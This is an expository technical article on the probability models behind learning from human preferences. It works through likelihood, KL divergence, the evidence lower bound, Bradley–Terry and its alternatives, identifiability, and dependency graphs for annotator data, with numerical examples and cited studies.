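# Variational inference and likelihood-based objectives for learning from human preferences

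## Preference data, likelihood and variational inference

Learning from human preferences trains AI models on people's judgements about which of two outputs is better. It suits tasks whose goal nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer in the right tone. Developers of language models use it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. Training minimises a loss function, which measures how badly the model fits the data, and most of the loss functions in use come from a probability model of how people choose. Deriving them requires likelihood, the probability a model assigns to the observed data, and variational inference, which replaces a distribution that is too hard to compute with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions.

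### From comparisons to a trained policy

Each item of preference data consists of a prompt x and two responses, y_w (the winner), which an annotator chose, and y_l (the loser), which the annotator rejected. The annotator gives no score or reason, and annotators often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites agreement rates between annotators of 68% in a summarisation project and 72% in one on following instructions. Two people who each independently pick the more popular response with probability 0.82 would agree about 70% of the time, so a single choice is decent evidence about a response but not proof. The methods therefore model the probability of choosing y_w rather than assume that y_w is better.

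The standard pipeline, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in detail, begins with a language model that can already follow instructions. Developers first fit a reward model, a network that outputs a number r(x, y) for how good response y is to prompt x. Nobody observes this number. Developers tune the network until it gives high probability to the recorded choices, usually through the Bradley–Terry model, in which that probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. They then train the language model itself, now called the policy and written π because it is a probability distribution over responses. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more probable. The objective is to maximise

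E_π[r(x, y)] − β KL(π, π_ref)

where E_π is the average over responses that the policy generates, π_ref is the reference policy (a frozen copy of the starting model), KL measures how far the policy has moved from it, and β sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because the reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a policy that chases it without restraint ends up with text that scores well and reads badly.

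OpenAI's InstructGPT (2022) used about 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning, while the open Tülu 3 recipe used roughly a million preference pairs. In 2026 recipes, preference training is one of several stages, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

### Likelihood and KL divergence

The likelihood is the probability that a model gives to the observed data, seen as a function of the model's parameters. Suppose an annotator compares ten pairs of responses and picks the longer one seven times. A crude model has one parameter p, the chance of picking the longer response, and the likelihood of this record is p⁷(1 − p)³. Maximum likelihood estimation means choosing the p that makes this largest, which is 0.7. In practice, people work with the natural logarithm of the likelihood, which turns the product into the sum 7 log p + 3 log(1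 − p). This sum is −6.11 at p = 0.7 and −6.93 at p = 0.5. The loss is the negative log-likelihood.

Lambert points out that maximising the average probability of the choices is a different problem from maximising their average log-probability. For the toy record, the average probability is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p), which is largest at p = 1. At that value, the model assigns zero probability to three of the ten recorded choices.

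KL divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

The KL divergence KL(P, Q) is zero when P and Q are the same and positive otherwise. It is not symmetric, because it averages over its first argument. With P = (0.5, 0.5) and Q = (0.75, 0.25), KL(P, Q) is 0.144 and KL(Q, P) is 0.131.

Maximising likelihood minimises a KL divergence. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) expresses the average loss in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example responses, as the entropy of the data distribution (its unavoidable randomness) plus KL(data, model). The entropy does not depend on the model, so lowering the loss lowers the KL by the same amount. In the ten comparisons, the average loss at p = 0.5 is 0.693, of which 0.611 is entropy and 0.082 is KL. Moving to p = 0.7 removes the KL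 term and leaves a loss of 0.611.

### Hidden variables and the evidence lower bound

Many useful models contain a latent variable z, a quantity that is never observed. It might record whether an annotator cares more about accuracy or about brevity. The model then has a prior p(z), which gives the probability of each value before any data, and a likelihood p(D | z) for the data D given that value. The posterior is the probability of z after seeing the data, and Bayes' rule supplies it:

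p(z | D) = p(z) p(D | z) / p(D),  with p(D) = Σ_z p(z) p(D | z)

The denominator p(D) in Bayes' rule is the likelihood of the data with z summed out, also known as the evidence. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) applies the rule to eleven types of user who differ in the weight they put on accuracy. The posterior probability of a type is its share of the population times an approximate likelihood of the user's choices, rescaled so that the eleven probabilities add to one. A user's choices all depend on the same type, so they are independent only once the type is fixed.

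The sum over eleven types is short, but other models can require much longer sums. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016), the standard review, gives the example of n observations that each belong to one of K hidden groups, whose averages are also unknown. The evidence, written as a sum over all possible assignments of observations to groups, has Kⁿ terms, which is more than 10³⁰ for two groups and a hundred observations. When z is a continuous vector, the sum becomes an integral, often with no closed form.

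Variational inference gets around this by choosing a distribution q(z) from a manageable family and moving it towards the posterior. The derivation needs one observation: p(D) = p(D, z) / p(z | D) for every value of z, so averaging over q leaves log p(D) unchanged. Then

log p(D) = E_q[log p(D, z) − log p(z | D)]

= E_q[log p(D, z) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z | D)]

= ELBO(q) + KL(q, p(z | D))

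The middle line only subtracts and adds log q(z). Its left half is the evidence lower bound (ELBO), and its right half is by definition the KL divergence from q to the true posterior. Since KL divergence is never negative, the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood, and the gap between them equals that divergence. Many papers, including Korbak et al., derive the bound from Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms. This derivation proves the bound but doesn't give the size of the gap.

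What makes the bound useful is that it needs only the prior, the likelihood given z, and q. The intractable parts have all gone into the KL term. And because log p(D) does not depend on q, every increase in the ELBO brings q closer to the posterior by the same amount. A small rearrangement shows what the ELBO trades off:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(D | z)] − KL(q, p(z))

One term rewards values of z that explain the data, and the other charges for leaving the prior.

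For example, an annotator might care about either accuracy or brevity, with prior probability 1/2 for each. The annotator picks an accurate but long response, a choice that has probability 0.9 under accuracy and 0.3 under brevity. The likelihood is then 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6, and the log-likelihood is log 0.6 ≈ −0.511. The exact posterior is 0.45/0.6 = 0.75 for accuracy and 0.25 for brevity.

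| q (accuracy / brevity) | Average log-likelihood | KL(q, prior) | ELBO | Gap to log 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 / 0.25 | −0.38 | 0.13 | −0.51 | 0 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | −0.65 | 0 | −0.65 | 0.14 |
| 1 / 0 | −0.11 | 0.69 | −0.80 | 0.29 |

The bound equals the log-likelihood when the approximating distribution is the exact posterior. At 0.5/0.5 it is lower by 0.144, which is the KL(P, Q) from the numerical example above, because the two distributions are the same. Putting all the probability on accuracy gives the observed choice the highest expected log-likelihood, but it also gives the lowest bound of the three because its KL divergence from the prior is so large.

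The gap between the bound and the log-likelihood does not affect the estimates of the model's other parameters if it stays the same size as they change, but usually it varies. If the share s of accuracy-minded annotators is also unknown, the log-likelihood of this one choice is log(0.3 + 0.6s), which is highest at s = 1. With q fixed at 0.5/0.5, the bound depends on s only through ½ log s + ½ log(1 − s), so it peaks at s = 1/2 whatever the annotator chose. The expectation–maximisation algorithm avoids this problem by resetting q to the exact posterior before each parameter update, but that requires a posterior simple enough to compute.

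The same bias appears at realistic scale. Balke, Bonhomme and Lamadon (2026), in *Indirect Variational Inference*, simulated workers' earnings from models with a hidden persistent component. In their simplest case the true posterior was Gaussian, and a flexible Gaussian q recovered the parameters well, but a q that treated the hidden values in different years as independent produced substantial biases. The optimiser worked properly in both cases. The biases arose because the independent family was too narrow, which a rising ELBO does not reveal.

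### Where variational inference enters preference learning

Variational inference enters preference learning in two places, which differ in what the hidden variable describes. In one, it describes the annotator. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes an influential method of this kind, Variational Preference Learning. Each user has a hidden vector z that represents their tastes. A neural network called the encoder takes the user's comparisons and outputs a distribution q(z). The reward model takes z as an extra input, so it can score the same response differently for different users. Training maximises the average log-probability of the user's choices minus the KL divergence from q to the prior, multiplied by an adjustable weight. When the weight is 1, this objective is the ELBO.

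In the other case, the response is the hidden variable and the policy under training is the approximating distribution q. Korbak and colleagues showed that the pipeline's objective, reward minus a KL penalty, is an ELBO of this sort. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) replaces the likelihood. Fan calls that factor a pseudo-likelihood, which is apt because it comes from a reward model and is not the probability of any recorded event. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same split into a bound plus a KL, with the logarithm of a normalising constant in place of log p(D).

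A single project can use variational inference both to learn the rewards and to train a policy on them. In reward learning, a poor q over annotators distorts the estimate of what people want. In policy training, q is the policy that users will talk to, so any gap between q and its target affects the responses they get.

### Label likelihood and text likelihood

"Likelihood" has two meanings in this field, and papers often don't specify which one applies. Label likelihood is the probability of the annotator's choice given the two responses. Text likelihood is the probability π(y | x) that the language model generates response y to prompt x. A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the text likelihood is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. Text likelihoods are typically much smaller than label likelihoods. A reward model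 might give a choice a label likelihood of 0.8, while a response of 200 tokens with probability 0.5 each has a text likelihood of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹.

Fitting a reward model maximises the likelihood of preference labels, while supervised fine-tuning maximises the likelihood of text. The two are confused when a method writes one in terms of the other, as in direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs by maximum likelihood without a separate reward model. Connecting them takes an extra assumption, which *Beyond RLHF* (2025) lists separately from the Bradley–Terry model and calls the crucial link for proving anything about the policy.

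With a fixed reference policy, the DPO loss on a pair depends on the policy only through the ratio π(y_w | x) / π(y_l | x). If training lowers the probability of the winning response from 0.4 to 0.1 and that of the losing response from 0.2 to 0.01, the ratio rises from 2 to 10, so the label likelihood rises and the loss falls. But the winning response is now only a quarter as probable as it was, and the share of probability on responses that no annotator compared has risen from 40% to 89%.

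The DPO loss can fall without the preferred response becoming more probable, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in two experiments in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In the first, they trained small models on one prompt at a time, with single-token responses to rule out other influences on the result. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. In the second, larger experiment, they used preference pairs meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%.

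One remedy is to add text likelihood to the loss, as *SLIME* (2026) does with a term that directly rewards the log-probability of the winning response. But text likelihood does not measure quality either. It tends to penalise length, because each additional token multiplies it by a number no greater than one, and it favours stock phrasing over unusual phrasing that may be just as good. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that raising the likelihood of the better responses did not consistently raise the win rate against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and that the best-performing models were not those that had raised the likelihood of the better responses and lowered that of the worse ones as far as possible.

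## Choosing a probability model for one comparison

The usual formula for the label likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Ernst Zermelo had already applied it to chess in the 1920s. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects more than twenty ways of arriving at it. The derivation from random utilities is the most useful one here, because changing the assumption about the noise gives a different model.

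### Bradley–Terry from noisy impressions

Suppose that an annotator forms an impression U(y) = r(x, y) + ε of each response, where ε is random noise, independent for each response, and then picks the response with the higher impression. Let the noise follow the Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve in which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e^(−t)). Write r and r′ for the rewards of y and y′. If y makes an impression u, the probability that y′ makes a weaker one is exp(−e^(r′−u)). Averaging over u gives

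P(y beats y′) = ∫ e^(r−u) exp(−e^(r−u)) exp(−e^(r′−u)) du

and the substitution s = e^(−u) turns this into

e^r ∫₀^∞ exp(−s(e^r + e^r′)) ds = e^r / (e^r + e^r′) = σ(r − r′)

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, apply this to annotation. Each response has one fixed utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the biased values determine the choice. They add that random choices based on fixed scores would lead to the same formula, so the fit cannot distinguish disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each one. The noise also sets the unit of reward, because doubling both the noise and all the rewards leaves every probability unchanged. With standard noise, a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) starts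 from a more general probabilistic reward model and likewise reaches Bradley–Terry only under specific distributional assumptions.

The reward-model loss is the average negative log-likelihood of the recorded choices:

L(r) = −average of log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes minimising the Bradley-Terry negative log-likelihood as logistic regression on reward differences. The loss is 0.693 for a pair with equal rewards, 0.127 when the chosen response leads by 2, and 2.127 when it trails by 2. The size of the gradient with respect to each reward difference equals the probability that the model gave to the rejected response, so pairs that the model already predicts well have little influence.

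### Other noise and other kinds of answer

The table lists the main alternatives. Δ is the reward difference r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard Gaussian.

| The annotator records | Model | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a winner | Bradley–Terry | σ(Δ) |
| a winner | Thurstone | Φ(Δ) |
| a ranking | Plackett–Luce | product of successive choices of the best remaining response |
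| a winner or a tie | Rao–Kupper | win σ(Δ − t), loss σ(−Δ − t), tie otherwise |
| a winner or a tie | Davidson | win : loss : tie = e^(Δ/2) : e^(−Δ/2) : θ |
| a grade | ordered logit | P(grade k or lower) = σ(c_k − Δ) |

Thurstone's model replaces the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar fits, but they differ in the tails. If a reward difference gives the better response a 75% chance of winning under either model, a difference five times as large leaves the weaker response a chance of about 1 in 240 under Bradley–Terry and about 1 in 2,700 under Thurstone. A mislabelled pair therefore affects a Thurstone fit more, which is a reason to prefer Bradley–Terry for noisy labels. Gaussian noise is more convenient when the errors on different responses are correlated, as when one person judges the same response several times.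 Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, reviews models for such dependent comparisons and finds them more realistic but numerically difficult.

The Plackett–Luce model is suited to rankings. It assumes that the annotator picks the best response with probability proportional to e^r, where r is the response's reward, then picks the best of the remainder in the same way, and so on. With rewards 1, 0 and −1, the correct order has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.486. Developers can instead split the ranking into three pairs and treat them as independent Bradley–Terry comparisons, but this assigns 12.7% of the probability to circular results, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no ranking can contain. A weakness of Plackett–Luce is its assumption that the odds between two responses do not depend on which other responses are available. If an annotator is evenly split between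 two responses and someone adds a near-copy of one, the model predicts that each of the three will be chosen a third of the time, although the annotator would probably still choose the response that was not copied half the time.

For ties, the Rao–Kupper model assumes that annotators declare a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold t. The Davidson model makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities, with constant θ. If equal responses tie half the time under both models (t = log 3, θ = 2), then at Δ = 1 Rao–Kupper gives 48% wins, 42% ties and 11% losses, while Davidson gives 39%, 47% and 14%. The choice of model matters even when ties are discarded. Under Davidson, the remaining comparisons still follow Bradley–Terry with the correct difference of 1, whereas under Rao–Kupper the odds of a win among them are 4.4 to 1, so a Bradley–Terry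 fit would give a difference of 1.47.

Discarding ties is common, but Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of keeping them in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. For each source sentence, they sampled 32 machine translations and scored them automatically. They paired the best with the worst as a clear preference, and the two with the closest scores as a tie. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better translation labelled as the winner, made translations worse at nearly every distance from the reference policy. Adding them as ties under either tie model did not cause this loss.

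Graded answers, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", are common in newer datasets. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises the usual approach of modifying the Bradley–Terry loss with hand-chosen numbers. Llama 2's developers subtracted a margin of 3, 2, 1 or 0 from the reward difference according to the grade, and others multiplied the loss by 3, 2 or 1. The ordered logit instead learns the cut-points c_k between grades. With cut-points at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, a reward difference of 1 gives probabilities of 27% for "much better", 35% for "slightly better", 20% for "equal", 14% for "slightly worse" and 5% for "much worse". With only two cut-points, at −t and t, the ordered logit is the Rao–Kupper model. The paper's models predicted the held-out grade to within one level about 85% of the time.

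### What comparisons leave undetermined

Annotators normally compare two responses to the same prompt, and only the difference in reward enters the likelihood. Adding any function c(x) of the prompt alone to the reward r(x, y) therefore leaves every probability unchanged, so even unlimited data would identify the reward only up to such a function. If a reward model gives 3 to an answer about tax and 1 to a poem, the comparisons are no evidence that the tax answer is better. Adding c(x) doesn't change which policy is optimal, because it adds the same amount whichever response the policy gives. But a developer who filters responses to many prompts with one cut-off score is relying on reward differences between prompts, which the data don't determine.

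Sun and colleagues argue for comparisons across prompts as well. Under the same model, enough of these would reduce the free constants to one overall constant. Statisticians with a fixed list of items set that constant by convention. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend making the scores sum to zero and prove that this gives the smallest total variance.

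### When a finite fit exists

Even with the constant fixed, the likelihood may have no maximum. In 1957, L. R. Ford published a proof that a maximum exists exactly when, for every division of the items into two non-empty groups, some member of each group has beaten some member of the other. Wu and colleagues restate this condition in terms of a graph with an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. It must be possible to follow the arrows from any item to any other.

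Hunter (2004), in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*, explains why the condition is needed. If one group wins every comparison against the rest, each doubling of e^r for all its members raises the likelihood. If the groups never meet, the data give no basis for rating one against the other. Butler and Whelan note in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* that a failure of Ford's condition can push estimated probabilities to 0 or 1 in the original model. Linking all the items through comparisons does not guarantee a finite fit, and *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out that one can check Ford's condition only after seeing the results.

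Language data almost never meet the condition. When a prompt has two responses and one judgement, the comparison graph has an arrow between them in only one direction, so the best-fitting separate scores are infinitely far apart. Sun and colleagues contrast this with a public chatbot arena, where 130 models had been compared more than 1.7 million times. A preference dataset with N responses often has only N/2 comparisons, while recovering N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N.

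Reward modelling avoids this problem by using a network to compute rewards from the text instead of estimating each score separately. A judgement on one prompt therefore also changes the rewards of similar responses to other prompts. The fitted rewards can still become infinite if some setting of the network orders every training pair correctly and the network can scale up its rewards, because larger rewards then keep lowering the loss. Regularisation or early stopping keeps them finite, so the size of a learned reward difference partly reflects those choices.

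How well the network generalises is mostly an empirical question. Sun and colleagues prove that the error in predicted probabilities shrinks with more data if the true reward is a smooth function of a known text embedding. Their bound falls roughly as n^(−s/(s+d)), where n is the number of pairs, s measures smoothness and d is the embedding's dimension. With s = 2 and d = 1,000, a thousand times more data lowers that factor by 1.4%, so the theorem is little help in predicting performance at realistic dataset sizes.

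Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, replace the yes-or-no test of whether the graph is connected with a measure of connectivity that also applies to neural networks. Connectivity is low when two reward functions can agree closely on the compared pairs and still differ widely on the test responses. They trained linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets, using a frozen Llama model's embeddings, and tested all four on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. Two safety-focused datasets had low connectivity to the test data and reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. SHP had the highest connectivity and reached 78.4%, despite having the smallest reward differences. UltraFeedback's own training data did best, at 82.2%. Only four datasets were tested, and the less connected of the two safety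 datasets was slightly more accurate, so the measure is more useful for flagging a poor match than for ranking datasets.

### Matching wins

Suppose annotators compare responses A, B and C ten times per pair. A beats B 7 times, B beats C 7 times, and A beats C 5 times. A then has 12 wins in total, B has 10 and C has 8. The log-likelihood is

12r_A + 10r_B + 8r_C − 10 Σ log(e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

with the sum running over the three pairs. Beyond the number of comparisons, the results enter only through the win totals. A likelihood of this form, with parameters multiplied by totals and a normalising term subtracted, belongs to an exponential family. Setting the derivative for r_A to zero gives

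12 = 10σ(r_A − r_B) + 10σ(r_A − r_C)

The right-hand side is A's expected number of wins, and the same equation holds for B and C. Maximum likelihood therefore matches each item's expected wins to its observed wins. By symmetry, B lies halfway between A and C, so the spacing d must satisfy σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.2, which gives d ≈ 0.27. The fitted probability is 0.57 that A beats B and that B beats C, and 0.63 that A beats C. A's expected wins are 5.7 + 6.3 = 12, equal to its observed wins.

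The fit matches the totals but gets all three rates wrong. Hamilton and colleagues show that odds multiply along a chain under Bradley–Terry. Odds of 7 to 3 for A over B and again for B over C therefore imply 49 to 9 for A over C, a probability of 0.84, but the observed rate is 0.5. Changing the noise does not help, because in any model where a larger reward difference means a larger chance of winning, A must beat C at least as often as it beats B. A Thurstone fit also gives 0.57 and 0.63.

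The fitted rewards also don't show the problem. If A had beaten B, B had beaten C and A had beaten C 6 times each, the totals would again be 12, 10 and 8, and the rewards would be identical. Detecting the failure requires comparing predicted and observed rates for each pair, which takes repeated judgements. Ten per pair are not many. By a likelihood-ratio test, a misfit this large would arise by chance about one time in seven if Bradley–Terry were true.

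In a reward model that is linear in features of the text, feature totals replace win totals. If length is one of the features, an unregularised fit exactly reproduces the average length of the chosen responses, whatever the reason annotators chose them.

### What the fit recovers when the model is false

Pukdee and colleagues give a general account of what happened to A, B and C. They start from the true preference rates in the data, without assuming that any reward produced them, and show that the expected Bradley–Terry loss splits into entropy and KL, as the supervised fine-tuning loss does. The KL part is a weighted average of

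KL(true rate, fitted rate)

over the compared pairs, with weights proportional to how often each pair appears. The fit is thus the closest Bradley–Terry model to the truth in this sense. In the example, the average loss of 0.675 consists of 0.638 entropy and 0.037 KL.

Because of the weights, the learned reward depends on which pairs the developers chose to compare. Suppose annotators compare A and C 100 times instead of 10 and still split evenly. The preference rates stay the same, but the spacing falls from 0.27 to 0.04, and the fitted probability that A beats B drops from 0.57 to 0.51.

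Pukdee and colleagues checked the theorem on two synthetic sets of preferences. One followed the Bradley–Terry model, and the other violated it but had the same closest Bradley–Terry fit. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the learned reward's error relative to that fit fell from 0.24 to 0.10 in the first case and from 0.25 to 0.07 in the second. The average error in predicted probabilities fell from 0.069 to 0.028 when the model was true, but only from 0.102 to 0.066 when it was false. A learned reward that converges as data accumulate is therefore no evidence that the model is correct.

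Pukdee and colleagues also show that Bradley–Terry fits the preference rates exactly if the chosen and rejected responses to a prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the source of chosen responses to its probability under the source of rejected ones. Pairs in which someone edited the rejected response to make the chosen one are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues treat them as a warning sign.

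### Whether a low loss gives the right order

Many uses of a reward model need only the order of the responses. If Bradley–Terry holds and the network can represent the true reward, minimising the loss exactly recovers the correct order on the compared pairs. If Bradley–Terry does not hold, even an exact minimum can give the wrong order. Suppose each pair is compared 10 times, and A beats B 6 times, A beats C 6 times and B beats C 9 times. The order A, B, C agrees with every majority, but B has 13 wins and A has 12. The fit matches each response's expected wins to its observed wins, so it ranks B above A and gives B a 54% chance of beating A.

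In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) prove a different negative result, about models whose loss is close to the minimum but does not reach it. They consider families of reward functions that always give almost equal rewards to some pairs of responses, such as near-synonyms. Suppose the data contain only one such pair, annotators always prefer the same response, and the largest reward gap any function in the family can produce is 0.01. The lowest possible logistic loss is then 0.688. A function that gives both responses the same reward has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher, but fails to rank the pair. Since the largest possible gap can be arbitrarily small, a nearly minimal logistic loss cannot guarantee a low ranking error in general.

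This is a worst case, and it affects pairs whose order may matter least. It also requires a limit on the size of the rewards, because a model family that can multiply rewards by any factor can turn a gap of 0.01 into a gap of 100. Mohri and Zhong's positive result removes this limit. If a model can order every pair in a finite set with perfectly consistent labels and can scale its rewards freely, its ranking error reaches zero as the loss goes to zero. A low loss above zero also limits the ranking error. Every misordered pair has a loss of at least 0.693, so an average loss of 0.1 means that at most 14% of pairs are in the wrong order. But real annotators are not perfectly consistent, and noisy labels usually keep the loss far above 0.1.

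To fix this, they subtract a margin m from the reward difference, which changes the loss to −log σ(Δ − m), and make m larger for responses that differ more in meaning. With a fixed margin, this is the Rao–Kupper loss for a win, with m as the tie threshold. In one test on 100 near-synonymous pairs, ordinary DPO stopped improving at a loss of 0.17. The average score gap was about 1.70 in the right direction, so the test showed incomplete fitting more than wrong ordering. The results on UltraFeedback are better evidence. Over five runs with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the adaptive margin raised ranking accuracy from 0.766 to 0.790 on pairs of clearly different responses and from 0.590 to 0.700 on the most ambiguous fifth of pairs, where the theory predicts the most trouble.

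## Drawing the dependency graph and reading the likelihood from it

The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability of one choice. A preference dataset contains thousands of choices, many made by the same people, and multiplying their probabilities is correct only if the choices are independent. We can check this with a directed graph that has one node for each quantity in the model. Arrows run into each node from its parents, the quantities its probability depends on, and must not form a loop.

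### The graph of a preference dataset

Let ℓ be the label, which records whether the annotator chose y or y′, and let z stand for whatever it is about an annotator that affects their choices. A typical model is then:

```
for each annotator:
    z
    for each comparison:
        x         →  y
        x         →  y′
        x, y, z   →  r
        x, y′, z  →  r′
        r, r′     →  ℓ
```

In a drawing, each "for each" line would be a plate, a box around the nodes that repeat. Buntine's *Operations for Learning with Graphical Models* credits plates to Spiegelhalter. *Chain Graphs for Learning* (2013) gives the simplest case, a biased coin, with the unknown bias outside the plate and the tosses inside it. In the preference model, z is inside the annotator plate but outside the comparison plate, so each annotator has a single z however many pairs they judge. Drawings also shade the nodes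 with known values, which here are x, y, y′ and ℓ.

Every node contributes one factor, its probability given its parents, and the joint probability is the product of these factors. A plate turns into a product over its copies:

p(everything) = ∏_annotators p(z) ∏_comparisons p(x) p(y | x) p(y′ | x) p(r | x, y, z) p(r′ | x, y′, z) p(ℓ | r, r′)

In most reward models, r is not random once its parents are known, because a network computes it from them. The two rewards then disappear as separate variables, and the last three factors reduce to σ(r(x, y, z) − r(x, y′, z)) when the annotator chose y. Summing over z gives the likelihood of the data:

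p(data) = ∏_annotators Σ_z p(z) ∏_comparisons p(x) p(y | x) p(y′ | x) p(ℓ | x, y, y′, z)

### When the sampling of prompts and responses drops out

The factors for the prompt and the two responses do not contain z, so they can move outside the sum over z. If they also share no parameters with the reward, they are constant with respect to the reward's parameters, and developers can drop them from the loss. Developers can therefore fit a reward model without modelling where the prompts came from or which language model wrote the responses.

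The argument needs three assumptions. Prompts must reach annotators independently of z, the responses must depend on the annotator only through the prompt, and the sampling process must not share unknown parameters with the reward. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) states the first formally: each prompt has the same probability for every type of annotator. Developers may still use earlier recorded choices to pick new pairs, because the selection then depends only on known quantities. But if a project manager sends medical questions to the doctors on the team and the dataset doesn't record who they are, the first assumption fails.

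It also fails when annotators write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) represents this with an arrow from the annotator's characteristics to the prompt. For example, medical experts ask more specialised questions than other users and also like more technical answers. Suppose that half the annotators are experts, who write technical prompts 80% of the time and prefer the detailed answer with probability 0.9. The others write technical prompts 20% of the time and prefer the detailed answer with probability 0.3. On technical prompts, the detailed answer wins 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 78% of comparisons, and on the rest it wins 42%. With randomly assigned prompts, it would win 60% on both kinds. A reward model without z will attribute the gap to the prompts, although each person's taste is the same for both kinds. The 78% is the right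 prediction for users who keep writing their own prompts, but it overestimates how often the whole population would prefer the detailed answer to a technical prompt.

Buntine proves a lemma that gives the same result graphically. If a node and all its parents are known, deleting the arrows into it leaves the model of the remaining quantities unchanged. The lemma does not allow deleting an arrow from z to x, because z is unknown, so p(x | z) stays inside the sum and the prompt becomes evidence about the annotator.

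Knowing z does not always solve the problem. The HH-RLHF dataset has one set of prompts for testing helpfulness and another for testing harmlessness. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a version to which other researchers had added synthetic labels, so that both sets had labels for both objectives. They varied how often the annotator's objective matched the prompt type and trained three reward models that had access to the objective. When the two always matched in training, all three models scored just under 55% on mismatched examples, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy improved as matches became less frequent. The most accurate model had an extra training term that discouraged its internal representation from encoding the prompt type.

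So the sampling process can affect what a model learns even when it drops out of the likelihood. In another experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar generated labels from scores for truthfulness and instruction-following, and varied the correlation between the two scores in the training data. Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 barely changed accuracy on similar test data (69.3% against 67.6%), but lowered it from 64.5% to 57.8% on test data where the correlation was negative.

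### Reading independence from the arrows

A test called d-separation uses the arrows alone to find which quantities are independent once others are known. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (2013), in *d-Separation*, define it through trails, which are paths that may run along arrows in either direction. Whether a node b blocks a trail between a and c depends on how the arrows meet there:

- In a → b → c or a ← b → c, b blocks the trail if its value is known and leaves it open otherwise.
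- In a → b ← c, b blocks the trail unless its value, or the value of something further along the arrows from b, is known.

If every trail between two nodes is blocked, the nodes are independent in every distribution that factorises according to the graph. If some trail is open, at least one such distribution makes them dependent, so no test based on the graph alone could find more independence. Geiger and colleagues also describe a test by Lauritzen and colleagues that is easier to do by hand. This test keeps only the two nodes, the known nodes and the ancestors of all of these, then joins any two parents that share a child and erases the arrowheads. The two nodes are independent if every remaining path between them goes through a known node.

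Two choices by the same annotator are connected by the trail ℓ₁ ← r₁ ← z → r₂ → ℓ₂. If z is known, it blocks the trail and the choices are independent. If z is unknown, the trail is open. (The parameters of the reward function also connect the choices, but during fitting they have fixed values.)

The annotator in the earlier example cares about either accuracy or brevity, and picks the accurate response with probability 0.9 or 0.3 respectively. The first accurate choice has probability 0.6 and raises the probability that they care about accuracy from 0.5 to 0.75. A second accurate choice then has probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. Two accurate choices in a row therefore have probability 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45, whereas they would have probability 0.6² = 0.36 if the choices were independent.

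This dependence is the main evidence about z, and removing annotator identities from the dataset removes it. In the example, the data would then show only that people chose the accurate response 60% of the time. The figure would be the same if everyone chose it with probability 0.6, or if half the population chose it with probability 1 and half with probability 0.2. Two choices from each identified annotator would distinguish these populations, because the probability of choosing the accurate response both times is 0.45 in the example, 0.36 in the first alternative and 0.52 in the second.

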